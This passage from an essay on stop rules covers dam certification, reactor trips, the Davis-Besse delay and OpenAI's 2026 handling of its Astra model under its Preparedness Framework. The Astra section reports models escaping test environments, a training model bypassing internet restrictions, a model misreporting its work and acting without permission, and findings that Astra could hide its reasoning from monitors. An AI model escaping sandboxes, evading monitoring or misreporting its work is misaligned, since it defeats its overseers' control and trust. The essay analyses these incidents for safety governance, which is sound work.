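One competent laboratory can replace another at a textile works, but dams are harder to audit because an engineer may need years to understand one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this. Large mining companies also buy many kinds of engineering work, so a certifier assigned at random to one of Vale's dams might still hope to be hired for something else. R would shrink, but it would not disappear unless the rules also barred the certifier from selling other services to the same client. AI developers usually choose the outside evaluators who test their models, which raises the same problem.

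Back-checks of dams would also have to work differently from those in Gujarat, where a college can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare its reading with the auditor's. At Brumadinho, Potamos and TÜV SÜD got almost the same number, so the certifier would have passed a back-check of its calculation, even though it was wrong to accept 1.05 as enough. A checker needs the power to question the conclusion, or somebody else has to fix the minimum in advance.

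### New rules for tailings dams

After the collapse, Brazil's mining agency banned upstream dams and set a minimum factor of safety of 1.3 for peak undrained strength. Certifiers can no longer choose the threshold, though they can still use favourable soil strengths.

In response, the UN Environment Programme, an investors' group and the mining industry's main association published the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020. The standard is voluntary, but the association's members have committed to it. It sets no single factor of safety, but it calls for conservative design against brittle failure, whatever the trigger, which addresses the problem that the panel's figure of 1.5 exposed.

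The standard also makes a named executive at each company answerable for the safety of its tailings dams. That executive chooses the engineer responsible for a dam, and the purchasing department may advise but not decide, which makes it harder to pick whoever is cheapest. The most dangerous dams need an independent safety review at least every five years. The reviewer must declare in writing that it follows good practice on conflicts of interest. It cannot review the same dam twice in a row, so it can't lose the next review by writing an unfavorable report. But the company still chooses and pays the reviewer, which may want other work from the company.

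After the collapse, prosecutors in Minas Gerais separated these roles further in their agreements with Vale. Vale paid the engineering firm AECOM to audit its dams, but AECOM reported to the prosecutors.

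## Nuclear reactors: automatic shutdown, legal operating limits and the Davis-Besse delay

Even when a reading is reported honestly, somebody has to act on it. In US nuclear power plants, machinery acts on the most urgent readings by shutting down the reactor before anyone has time to think about the cost. For slower problems, the operating licence gives the plant's owner a fixed number of hours to make a repair or shut down, and only the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can allow more time. These rules bind owners more tightly than anything did at the Nicoll Highway or Pohang. But the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio ran until February 2002 with acid eating through the steel lid of its reactor vessel, while its measured leak rate stayed under the limit.

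### How a reactor trips

A reactor gets its heat from a chain reaction, which stops when control rods drop into the core. Engineers call it a trip when the rods drop all at once. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, follows one trip signal. Four sensors measure the pressure of the cooling water, and each sends its reading to an electronic switch with a preset value, in this case 2,385 pounds per square inch (about 164 bar). Each switch keeps a relay supplied with current until the pressure reaches that value. When two of the four relays lose current, circuit breakers open and cut the power to the machinery that holds up the rods, and the rods fall.

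Davis-Besse's reactor came from a different maker, Babcock & Wilcox, but worked on the same principle. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS System Description*, roller nuts grip a screw to hold up each rod, and they let go when the current stops. If a sensor loses power, its channel counts toward a trip. A power failure therefore stops the reactor instead of disabling its protection, so stopping is the default built into the hardware. The operators can also trip the reactor by hand, but they can't hold the rods up once the breakers have opened.

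The drawback of an automatic stop is that it acts on false readings too. Using several sensors makes this much rarer. Suppose that in any given week each sensor has a 1% chance of sending a false alarm, and that if the pressure really does get too high, each sensor has a 1% chance of missing it. Suppose also that the sensors fail independently and that any two false alarms in the same week overlap. When a trip takes two votes out of four, a false trip requires at least two false alarms:

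6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.06%

A missed trip requires at least three sensors to miss the rise in pressure:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0004%

| Votes needed for a trip | False trip in a week | Missed trip when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor on its own | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of four | 3.9% | 0.000001% |
| Two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| All four | 0.000001% | 3.9% |

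Requiring two out of four sensors to trip gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed ones than relying on a single sensor. With one gauge, you can only reduce false alarms by accepting more missed ones. The builder who blamed a wheelbarrow for a reading of 5.2 mm would have found it harder to explain away four gauges.

Technicians can bypass one channel to test it, and the reactor then trips if two of the other three signal a trip. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a missed trip rises to 0.03%, about 75 times the chance with all four channels in service. An interlock prevents anyone from bypassing a second channel at the same time.

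The weakness of these sums is that they assume the sensors fail independently. If one sensor failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all four at once, such as a technician calibrating them all wrongly, the chance of a missed trip rises from 0.0004% to about 0.01%. Idaho National Laboratory's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary* estimates from operating records for 1984 to 1998 that Davis-Besse's automatic trip would fail about 1.6 times in a million demands, with shared causes making up more than 99% of that figure. In February 1983 both trip breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey stuck when the automatic signal came, and the operators had to trip the reactor by hand. The same thing had happened three days earlier, but nobody had realised.

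### Hours written into the licence

Most faults don't need a response within seconds. For these, every US reactor licence includes technical specifications, a set of legal limits on how the owner may run the plant. The owner proposes them on the basis of its safety analysis and the NRC approves them. The governing regulation is section 50.36 of the federal nuclear rules, and its current text, eCFR's *Technical specifications*, requires several kinds of limit:

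- Safety limits protect the barriers that keep radioactive material in. If the reactor exceeds one, the owner must shut it down and may not restart until the NRC agrees.
- Settings for the automatic trips must leave enough room for the trip to correct the problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit.
- Limiting conditions for operation state the least that must be in working order. If the plant fails to meet one, the owner must shut down or take whatever remedial steps the licence allows.

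In a typical Westinghouse plant, the cooling water is normally at 2,235 pounds per square inch, the reactor shuts down automatically at 2,385, and the safety limit is 2,735. The owner needs a licence amendment to change one of these numbers, which normally means public notice and 30 days for comment. Engineers therefore can't recalculate a limit and carry on, as those at the Nicoll Highway did.

Limiting conditions usually set a time limit for fixing a problem before the reactor must shut down. They tend to require every backup to be working, so losing one leaves the plant with less protection but not in immediate danger. Shutting down also carries some risk. The NRC regards a reactor as safest when running steadily or fully shut down, and moving between those states can strain equipment. The time limit is based on engineering judgement, typical repair times and sometimes a risk calculation.

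Reactor operators regularly check the cooling system for leaks by comparing the water they have put into it with the water still in it and the water they have collected from known leaks. They call any missing water unidentified leakage, and the usual limit is 1 US gallon (3.8 litres) a minute. A result of 1.3 gallons a minute would be over the limit.

| Hours since the reading | What the licence requires |
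|---|---|
| 0 | The clock starts |
| 4 | Leakage is back to 1 gallon a minute or less |
| 10 | If not, the chain reaction has stopped |
| 40 | The reactor is in cold shutdown, with its water below boiling point |

No leakage is allowed through the wall of the reactor vessel or its pipes, and the owner doesn't get the first four hours. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, Davis-Besse's licence allows six hours for the first stage of the shutdown after such a leak and 30 for the second.

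The clock starts without anyone having to agree that the leak is dangerous. An owner that ran the reactor past the deadline would break the terms of its licence, and the NRC has full-time inspectors at each plant. So p, the chance that somebody enforces the penalty in the opening inequality, is high.

### Permission to carry on

A repair deadline would sometimes force a shutdown that makes nobody safer. Suppose one of a plant's two emergency generators breaks down, the licence allows 72 hours to repair it, and a replacement part will arrive a day late. The owner can then ask the NRC for a formal waiver called a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce a particular licence condition for a stated time.

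The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) requires the owner to explain what caused the fault, why the owner could not reasonably have avoided the situation, and why there is no time to amend the licence. The owner also needs a plan to offset the extra danger, for example by postponing other maintenance. The burden of proof is on the owner throughout. The time limit still applies while the NRC considers the request, so the owner has to comply with the licence if no answer comes in time.

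The extra risk has to be small too. The NRC's measure is

added risk = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × extra time

and the guideline figure is 5 in 10 million. Suppose the normal frequency of core damage is 2 in 100,000 per year, and 6 in 100,000 with the generator out of action. Three extra days add about 3.3 in 10 million, which is acceptable. Five days add about 5.5 in 10 million, which is too much unless the owner can bring the risk down in some other way. An owner can also make its case in words where it can't model the risk.

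The head of the NRC's regional office decides whether to grant a waiver, with the agreement of the reactor office at headquarters. The staff make their own estimate of the risk. They normally hold the calls on a recorded line, and members of the public can request the recordings under freedom of information law. The owner must follow up in writing within two working days, even if the NRC has refused, and the NRC then has two working days to reply in writing. The guidance rules out waivers for planned maintenance, for convenience, or for running beyond a safety limit. Even when the NRC grants a waiver, its enforcement policy is normally to take action over any earlier violation that led to the request.

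A reactor operator that needs a waiver must get it from the NRC, and the waiver expires within days, unlike the launch waivers that Lawrence Mulloy granted himself at NASA.

The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 20 waivers in 2003, but only 16 in the six years from 2020 to 2025, for a fleet of more than 90 reactors. It shows two refusals since 2000. Owners usually talk to NRC staff informally first, and the list omits requests they drop at that stage, so the few refusals don't necessarily mean that the NRC approves almost every request.

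In November 2025 the NRC's commissioners approved a revised enforcement policy that extends waivers to non-power facilities, including research reactors, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in its summary, *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025). The policy took effect in February 2026 and also covers power plants in the early stages of decommissioning. NRC staff must still be "clearly satisfied" that a waiver is consistent with public safety.

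### Davis-Besse and the 31 December deadline

The cooling water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. The lid of the reactor vessel, known as the head, is a thick steel dome. Dozens of metal tubes pass through it to connect the control rods to the machinery above. In early 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina, whose reactors came from the same maker, found cracks running around some of these tubes. If a crack went far enough around, the water pressure could blow the tube out and leave a hole in the head.

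In a bulletin to plant owners on 3 August 2001, the NRC asked those with the most susceptible reactors to inspect the tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection meant shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to keep running until the end of March 2002, when it planned to stop for refuelling anyway. According to NIRS, operators of every other US plant like Davis-Besse had already found cracks.

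NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later, the director of the NRC's reactor office accepted 16 February instead, on condition that FirstEnergy took precautions such as putting an extra operator in the control room. The NRC never issued the order. The new date gave FirstEnergy 47 of the 90 extra days it had wanted, close to an even split. Bargains over money often end this way, although the split doesn't prove that this was one.

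The plant shut down on 16 February and inspectors found cracked tubes, as expected. On 7 March workers found a hole in the head about the size of a pineapple, which nobody had predicted. Boric acid had leaked through the cracks and eaten away the steel. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that only 6.35 mm of stainless steel remained where there had been 165 mm of carbon steel. The stainless steel was a lining meant to prevent corrosion, but it had been holding back the full pressure of the reactor. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

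### Why the leak limit didn't catch it

Unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse was mostly between 0.1 and 0.25 gallons a minute in the two years before the shutdown. The limit was 1 gallon a minute, so the leakage never started the countdown to a required shutdown.

A much smaller leak can do serious damage. If 0.02 gallons a minute (about 110 litres a day) escapes through a cracked tube, and the water contains 1,000 parts per million of boron, the leak leaves behind roughly 600 grams of boric acid a day, or more than 200 kg a year. Ordinary drips from valves and seals would have constantly exceeded a limit low enough to catch that leak. The NRC's standard specifications justify the 1-gallon limit as a reasonable minimum for the instruments to detect, and it had little to do with how much acid the head could withstand.

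The zero limit on leaks through the vessel was much closer to the real danger, and the plant had been breaking it, probably for years. But no instrument could show whether water came from a cracked tube or a dripping valve. Someone had to inspect the vessel head to find out whether the limit required a shutdown, and the owner had to shut down the reactor first to do that thoroughly.

People had seen signs of trouble during earlier outages. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the Ohio broadcaster Ideastream (2002) that by 1998 the boric acid on the head was too thick for anyone to see the metal. An NRC official said in the same programme that staff had used crowbars to break off deposits. In Lochbaum's view, the acid alone should have raised the alarm, because the plant's design requirements did not allow any there. The GAO report includes a photograph,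 shown to an NRC inspector in 2000, of rust and acid on the head. No one had set a numerical limit for any of these signs, so each person who saw them had to judge whether they mattered.

### Was the delay about money?

The NRC's inspector general concluded in a report of 30 December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Unlike the Dutch state at Groningen, the NRC had no share in the plant's income, but one of its official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on owners. The inspector general also found that staff seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe should have been enough. Roger Boisjoly had complained of a similar reversal of the burden of proof on the night before the Challenger launch.

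The NRC's chairman replied for all the commissioners nine days later, in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted one of the five findings in part and rejected the rest as unjustified, unfair and misleading. He said the bulletin had always allowed owners to argue for a later date. The relevant staff had agreed unanimously that cracked tubes posed no significant safety concern before 16 February, the inspector general had not challenged their analysis, and the cracks were within the range they had predicted. He added that nobody at the NRC had known about the hole when it made the decision, and called criticising the delay because of the hole "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

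Much of this is fair. The staff had estimated the chance that a tube would blow out and, as far as anyone can tell, did it well. But their estimate covered only the danger they had in mind. An inspection can also reveal dangers that nobody has thought of, and a calculation of how much risk the delay would add leaves out that benefit.

The inspector general's account of how the staff gave up the 31 December deadline is more troubling. They had chosen the date, without any scientific analysis, because it gave owners five months to prepare. When others asked why 31 December was any safer than 1 January, they had no good answer. Almost any threshold is open to the same objection. A crack of 5.1 mm is barely more dangerous than one of 5 mm, and one of 5.2 mm is barely more dangerous than one of 5.1 mm. A deadline can be useful even if the exact day is arbitrary, but the people defending it have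 to be allowed to make that argument.

FirstEnergy never had to apply for a waiver, because no reading had passed a limit. The 47-day delay came out of talks about an order that the NRC had drafted but not issued. Under the current waiver guidance, an owner that wants one more day to fix a generator must put its case in writing within two working days. The NRC published its full reasoning for the Davis-Besse delay on 3 December 2002, a year after the decision. Meserve partly accepted the criticism that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure that both sides understood the precautions in the same way.

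### What FirstEnergy paid

The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement power. In 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine up to then. In January 2006 the subsidiary agreed to pay a further $28 million to avoid prosecution. It accepted that the government could prove that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in autumn 2001 while arguing for the later date. Juries convicted two former employees, who received probation, and acquitted a contractor.

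This weakens Meserve's defence, although he could not have known it in January 2003. The case for waiting rested partly on what FirstEnergy told the NRC about its earlier inspections of the reactor head. Formal waivers have the same weakness, because they also rely on the owner's claims. The guidance tells NRC staff to check those claims as far as practicable, but they can't easily check the condition of a reactor head while the plant is running.

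The penalties came to about a twentieth of what the outage cost. In the opening inequality, the company's own loss was far larger than F, and a burst head would have cost it even more. Even so, FirstEnergy did not stop in December, presumably because the people who argued for the delay did not believe anything serious was wrong with the head.

### What an automatic stop can cover

Reactor pressure suits an automatic shutdown because instruments measure it continuously, engineers know roughly how much the system can bear, and a dangerous rise can happen too fast for people to meet and decide. Dropping the control rods is also quick, and the owner can restart within days if the alarm was false. The corrosion under a crust of acid at Davis-Besse was poorly suited to an automatic shutdown because no instrument measured it, it developed over years, and fixing it required a long and expensive shutdown.

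Automation can still help when people must decide whether to stop. A reactor's manual trip button and OpenAI's central stop service both carry out a halt quickly once somebody orders one. At Davis-Besse, the difficulty arose before that point, because people disagreed about whether to inspect the reactor.

In February 2003 the NRC ordered the owners of all reactors of this general type to inspect the reactor vessel heads at set intervals, and more often for the most susceptible heads. The order did not require anyone to measure corrosion in a running reactor or to prove that a particular head was damaged. An owner that wanted to put off an inspection now had to persuade the NRC to relax a legal order.

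## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra model, 2026

The owner of Davis-Besse needed a regulator's agreement to keep its reactor running. OpenAI wrote its own stop threshold, runs most of the tests that show whether a model has passed it, and decides how to respond. Its safety framework of April 2025 called for a halt to development if a model reached a level of danger that the company named Critical. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached this level. It paused part of its work, continued the rest under stricter controls, and released Astra 27 days later.

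### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to one: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and automating AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes a known danger much worse, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

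For hacking, the two thresholds look like this:

| | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful security flaws |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |

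If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The framework has an appendix of example safeguards for High but nothing equivalent for Critical, so OpenAI could meet this unusual restart condition by writing the missing standard itself. It would also have to meet a requirement elsewhere in the framework that safeguards at Critical sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI knew that this part was unfinished. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and in August 2026 it was still planning an update.

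The threshold is also described in words and has no number. OpenAI sets pass marks in advance for its automated tests, but these only indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. The finding rests on what the framework calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A builder with a 5 mm limit can argue that a wheelbarrow knocked the gauge, but not about what 5 mm means. With OpenAI's threshold, two honest experts could easily disagree about how many systems count as "many".

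*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay about the first version of the framework, raised a different objection. A developer that stops only once a model is Critical has already built a Critical model, so the essay suggested stopping whenever further work could plausibly produce one. Earthquake engineers set a red light well below the magnitude they fear for the same reason. The problem is worse for automated AI research, where one sign of Critical is that a model has cut the time between generations of AI models to a fifth of its 2024 length for several months. If "several" means six, OpenAI would have made 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop. The framework also lists an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, but gives no test for recognising one.

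### If a rival goes first

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm when an unprotected rival model is already available, because many attackers will use that one instead. Suppose safeguards cost 40 and a disaster would do 5,000 of harm, as in the opening example. If no other dangerous model exists, the safeguards cut the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, which avoids an expected loss of 100. If an unprotected rival model is available, they might cut the chance by only half a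 percentage point, which avoids an expected loss of 25, less than their cost.

But every developer can make this calculation, and each one that acts on it gives the others a reason to do the same. The last condition stops OpenAI from being less careful than the rival, so the most careless developer sets the minimum for everyone. The clause does not mention the halt, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard, and a lower standard is easier to specify. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

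### Who decides

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

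Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive can move the threshold, waive it, or decide that a model has not reached it. Only the board can overrule those decisions. Under the definition in the opening section, the rule binds the chief executive only if they would lose more than they gain by setting it aside.

In summer 2026, OpenAI had much to gain from continuing. It and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had just said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But ignoring the threshold could also hurt the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems had already left. The company also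 faced some legal risk, because a watchdog had accused it in February of breaking California's AI safety law with an earlier model. OpenAI denied the accusation, Fortune (2026) reported.

Staff differ from a court as enforcers because they can see the readings. A company that hides a result from the public still has to hide it from the people who ran the test. This raises p, the chance that somebody enforces a penalty, but only while people who would object still work there.

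### From "cannot rule out" to release

- **July 2026.** OpenAI models under test break out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.
- **7 August.** OpenAI announces, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It pauses internal work with Astra that does not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.
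- **18 August.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The pause covered the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run is still on hold, while smaller runs continue. OpenAI also says that it will revise the framework.
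- **28 August.** OpenAI restarts the large run.
- **1 September.** In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declares that Astra has reached Critical and that its safeguards are good enough for release.
- **3 September.** OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra.

It is unclear how much of the two-week pause was a response to the threshold. The September post says OpenAI paused after the July incident to make its training systems more secure, but the August post gives both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Neither post says when the two weeks began, so some of the pause may have come before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. The pause on non-compliant Astra work was the more direct response to the threshold.

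Even so, OpenAI reported that the slowdown came at great cost and delayed its research. Some of that cost is permanent, because the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

In the Fortune report *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) read the framework as committing OpenAI to pause model development at the Critical threshold while it worked out further safeguards. On this strict reading, OpenAI fell short. Some training and testing of Astra continued since it already met the new controls, and smaller runs continued while the largest waited. In August, Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

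Sean Heelan, a security researcher, made a related criticism in September. In his view, OpenAI started from the position that its training must go ahead and that it would try to minimise incidents. He thought the company should instead not train until it could guarantee that it would not interfere with anyone else's systems.

The lenient reading also has support. An earlier report, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), described the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, likewise describes the framework as requiring safeguards for internal use, and reports that OpenAI paused the work that lacked them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means developers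 give themselves enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, rather than wait for a fixed period.

The best argument for this reading is that a halt is meant only to stop a dangerous model from running without enough protection. Some protected work is needed to find out how dangerous the model is. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work (alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend) into the new secure environments first. A complete stop in August would have delayed that work too.

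That argument justifies continuing to test Astra, but it is a weaker justification for continuing to train it, because "further development" would ordinarily include training a model to be more capable. The work also continued while OpenAI was still writing the stronger security requirements. On 18 August it said it had defined them over the preceding weeks and had started to put them in place. If the framework's halt applied from 7 August, OpenAI did not fully comply with it.

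Whether the halt requirement applied depends on timing. It covers models that have reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. For a model that may be about to reach Critical, the framework calls for extra safeguards and extreme caution, which fairly describes what OpenAI did. On 1 September, OpenAI formally found that the model had reached Critical and, in the same post, declared the safeguards sufficient. The large run had restarted four days earlier. On the most literal reading, OpenAI never had to halt, because the threshold and the restart condition were met on the same day.

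A lawyer could defend that, but it leaves the stop rule with very little force. A developer that chooses when to make the finding can delay it until its safeguards are ready. A nuclear plant's repair deadline, by comparison, applies whether or not the owner accepts that there is a danger. The framework could have had the same effect if it had required a halt as soon as OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical.

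### What OpenAI settled only afterwards

| Part of the stop rule | Fixed in April 2025 | Settled in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored quantity | Ability to find and exploit security flaws | Which tests and expert trials to rely on |
| Stop threshold | The description of Critical | Whether the results matched it |
| Action | Halt further development | Which work to pause, and for how long |
| Restart condition | Specify a Critical standard | The standard itself |
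| Decider | Leadership, with advice and oversight | No change |

OpenAI could not choose all of its tests in advance, because older tests become less reliable when models can recall published flaws from their training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that this score overstated Astra's ability. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended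 operating system.

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, although it could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. It deserves credit for interpreting an ambiguous threshold against its own interest, but by then the safeguards were ready and the classification no longer stopped anything. The announcement of 7 August is better evidence of good faith, because OpenAI did not yet know how long the delay would last.

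The restart condition mattered most. OpenAI's September post gives evidence that the safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick models into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers gave the models very hard tasks and left nearby systems open as bait, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

These are big improvements, but the post does not say what scores Astra needed. Would 85% have been enough? Suppose an attacker tries eight different tricks and each has an 8.5% chance of getting past the model. The chance that at least one works is

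1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51%

OpenAI also backs up the model's refusals with other defences, including automatic filters and limits on who can use the most advanced hacking features, so the safeguards as a whole may well have been adequate. But without a pass mark published in advance, outsiders could rely only on OpenAI's assurance that they were.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

The August changes included a smaller stop rule with much less room for interpretation. Automatic monitors watch models in training and testing. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

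This rule makes stopping the default when the teams can't tell whether an alert is real. Suppose the monitors send 100 alerts, of which 5 are real, and the teams can settle 60 of them within half an hour, including 3 of the real ones. That leaves 40 unsettled alerts, 2 of them real. If the teams had to prove a breach before pausing, both of those breaches would continue. OpenAI's rule stops both but also causes 38 unnecessary pauses. This is worthwhile if a pause wastes a few hours of computing and a breach could do serious damage. It becomes less worthwhile if false alarms are so common that people start to declare alerts false out of habit.

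A real alert soon tested the rule. On 20 September, a model in training that was not supposed to have live internet access found a gap in the service that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this failure caused confusion about whether the run was meant to stop at all. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

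If this was a top-priority alert, the run went on about two hours too long. Nobody seems to have defied the rule. People had come to rely on the automatic stop, and when it didn't trigger, they took that as a sign that they might not need to stop. The operators at the Salem reactor in 1983 also had to step in when an automatic shutdown failed, but they had a button and knew that the reactor should have shut down. OpenAI has since built a central service that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

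### A wider pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI took broader action after the September breach than it had in August. It paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. It also decided never to resume training the model that had found the gap. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account.

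No capability threshold triggered this. OpenAI explained that its safety argument for the training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, which turned out to be false. The design level at the Nicoll Highway was supposed to prompt a review in the same way. A broken assumption is easier to recognise than a Critical model, because the developer wrote the assumption down beforehand and whether the model reached the internet is a yes-or-no question.

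At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also more often continued tasks without asking permission, Jain said, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz congratulated OpenAI for the decision and for being open about it, but warned that such failures would keep happening.

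OpenAI gave up fairly little by stopping this time. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a leading product to sell, and it hoped to train later models from the same base. The water repair crews in the opening section stopped easily for a similar reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that lies about its work is also a worse product, so safety and profit both favored cancelling it. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

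### Safety cases and an outside test

On 28 September OpenAI proposed making stopping the default for training as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

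The guidelines ask for records that a model cannot tamper with, repeated attempts to break out of the training environment, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve a run.

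Mowshowitz thought even full compliance would not be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, but it would be far better than current practice. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto as well, so that one level of management did not hold all the power to approve. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted breach as an incident even if it was blocked, which would give the company more warnings to learn from, much as small earthquakes did at Pohang.

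By November OpenAI had extended the idea beyond training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The advisory group "may" review these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. The mine at Brumadinho also needed engineers' signatures to keep running, and the engineers signed. OpenAI's reviews have the same weakness as long as everyone whose approval is required works for OpenAI.

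Under OpenAI's framework, outsiders' findings can inform the decision to release a model, but the company's leadership makes it. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests AI models, of how easily monitors could follow Astra's written reasoning. Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out any reasoning. It also had more control over the reasoning it did write, and kept to a constraint the institute set on how to reason in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute concluded that such abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, which is one of the safeguards OpenAI relies on. But the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. It also did not test directly whether Astra evades monitors, so its findings give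 reason for concern about that safeguard but do not prove that it fails.

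## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026, and other developers' halt clauses

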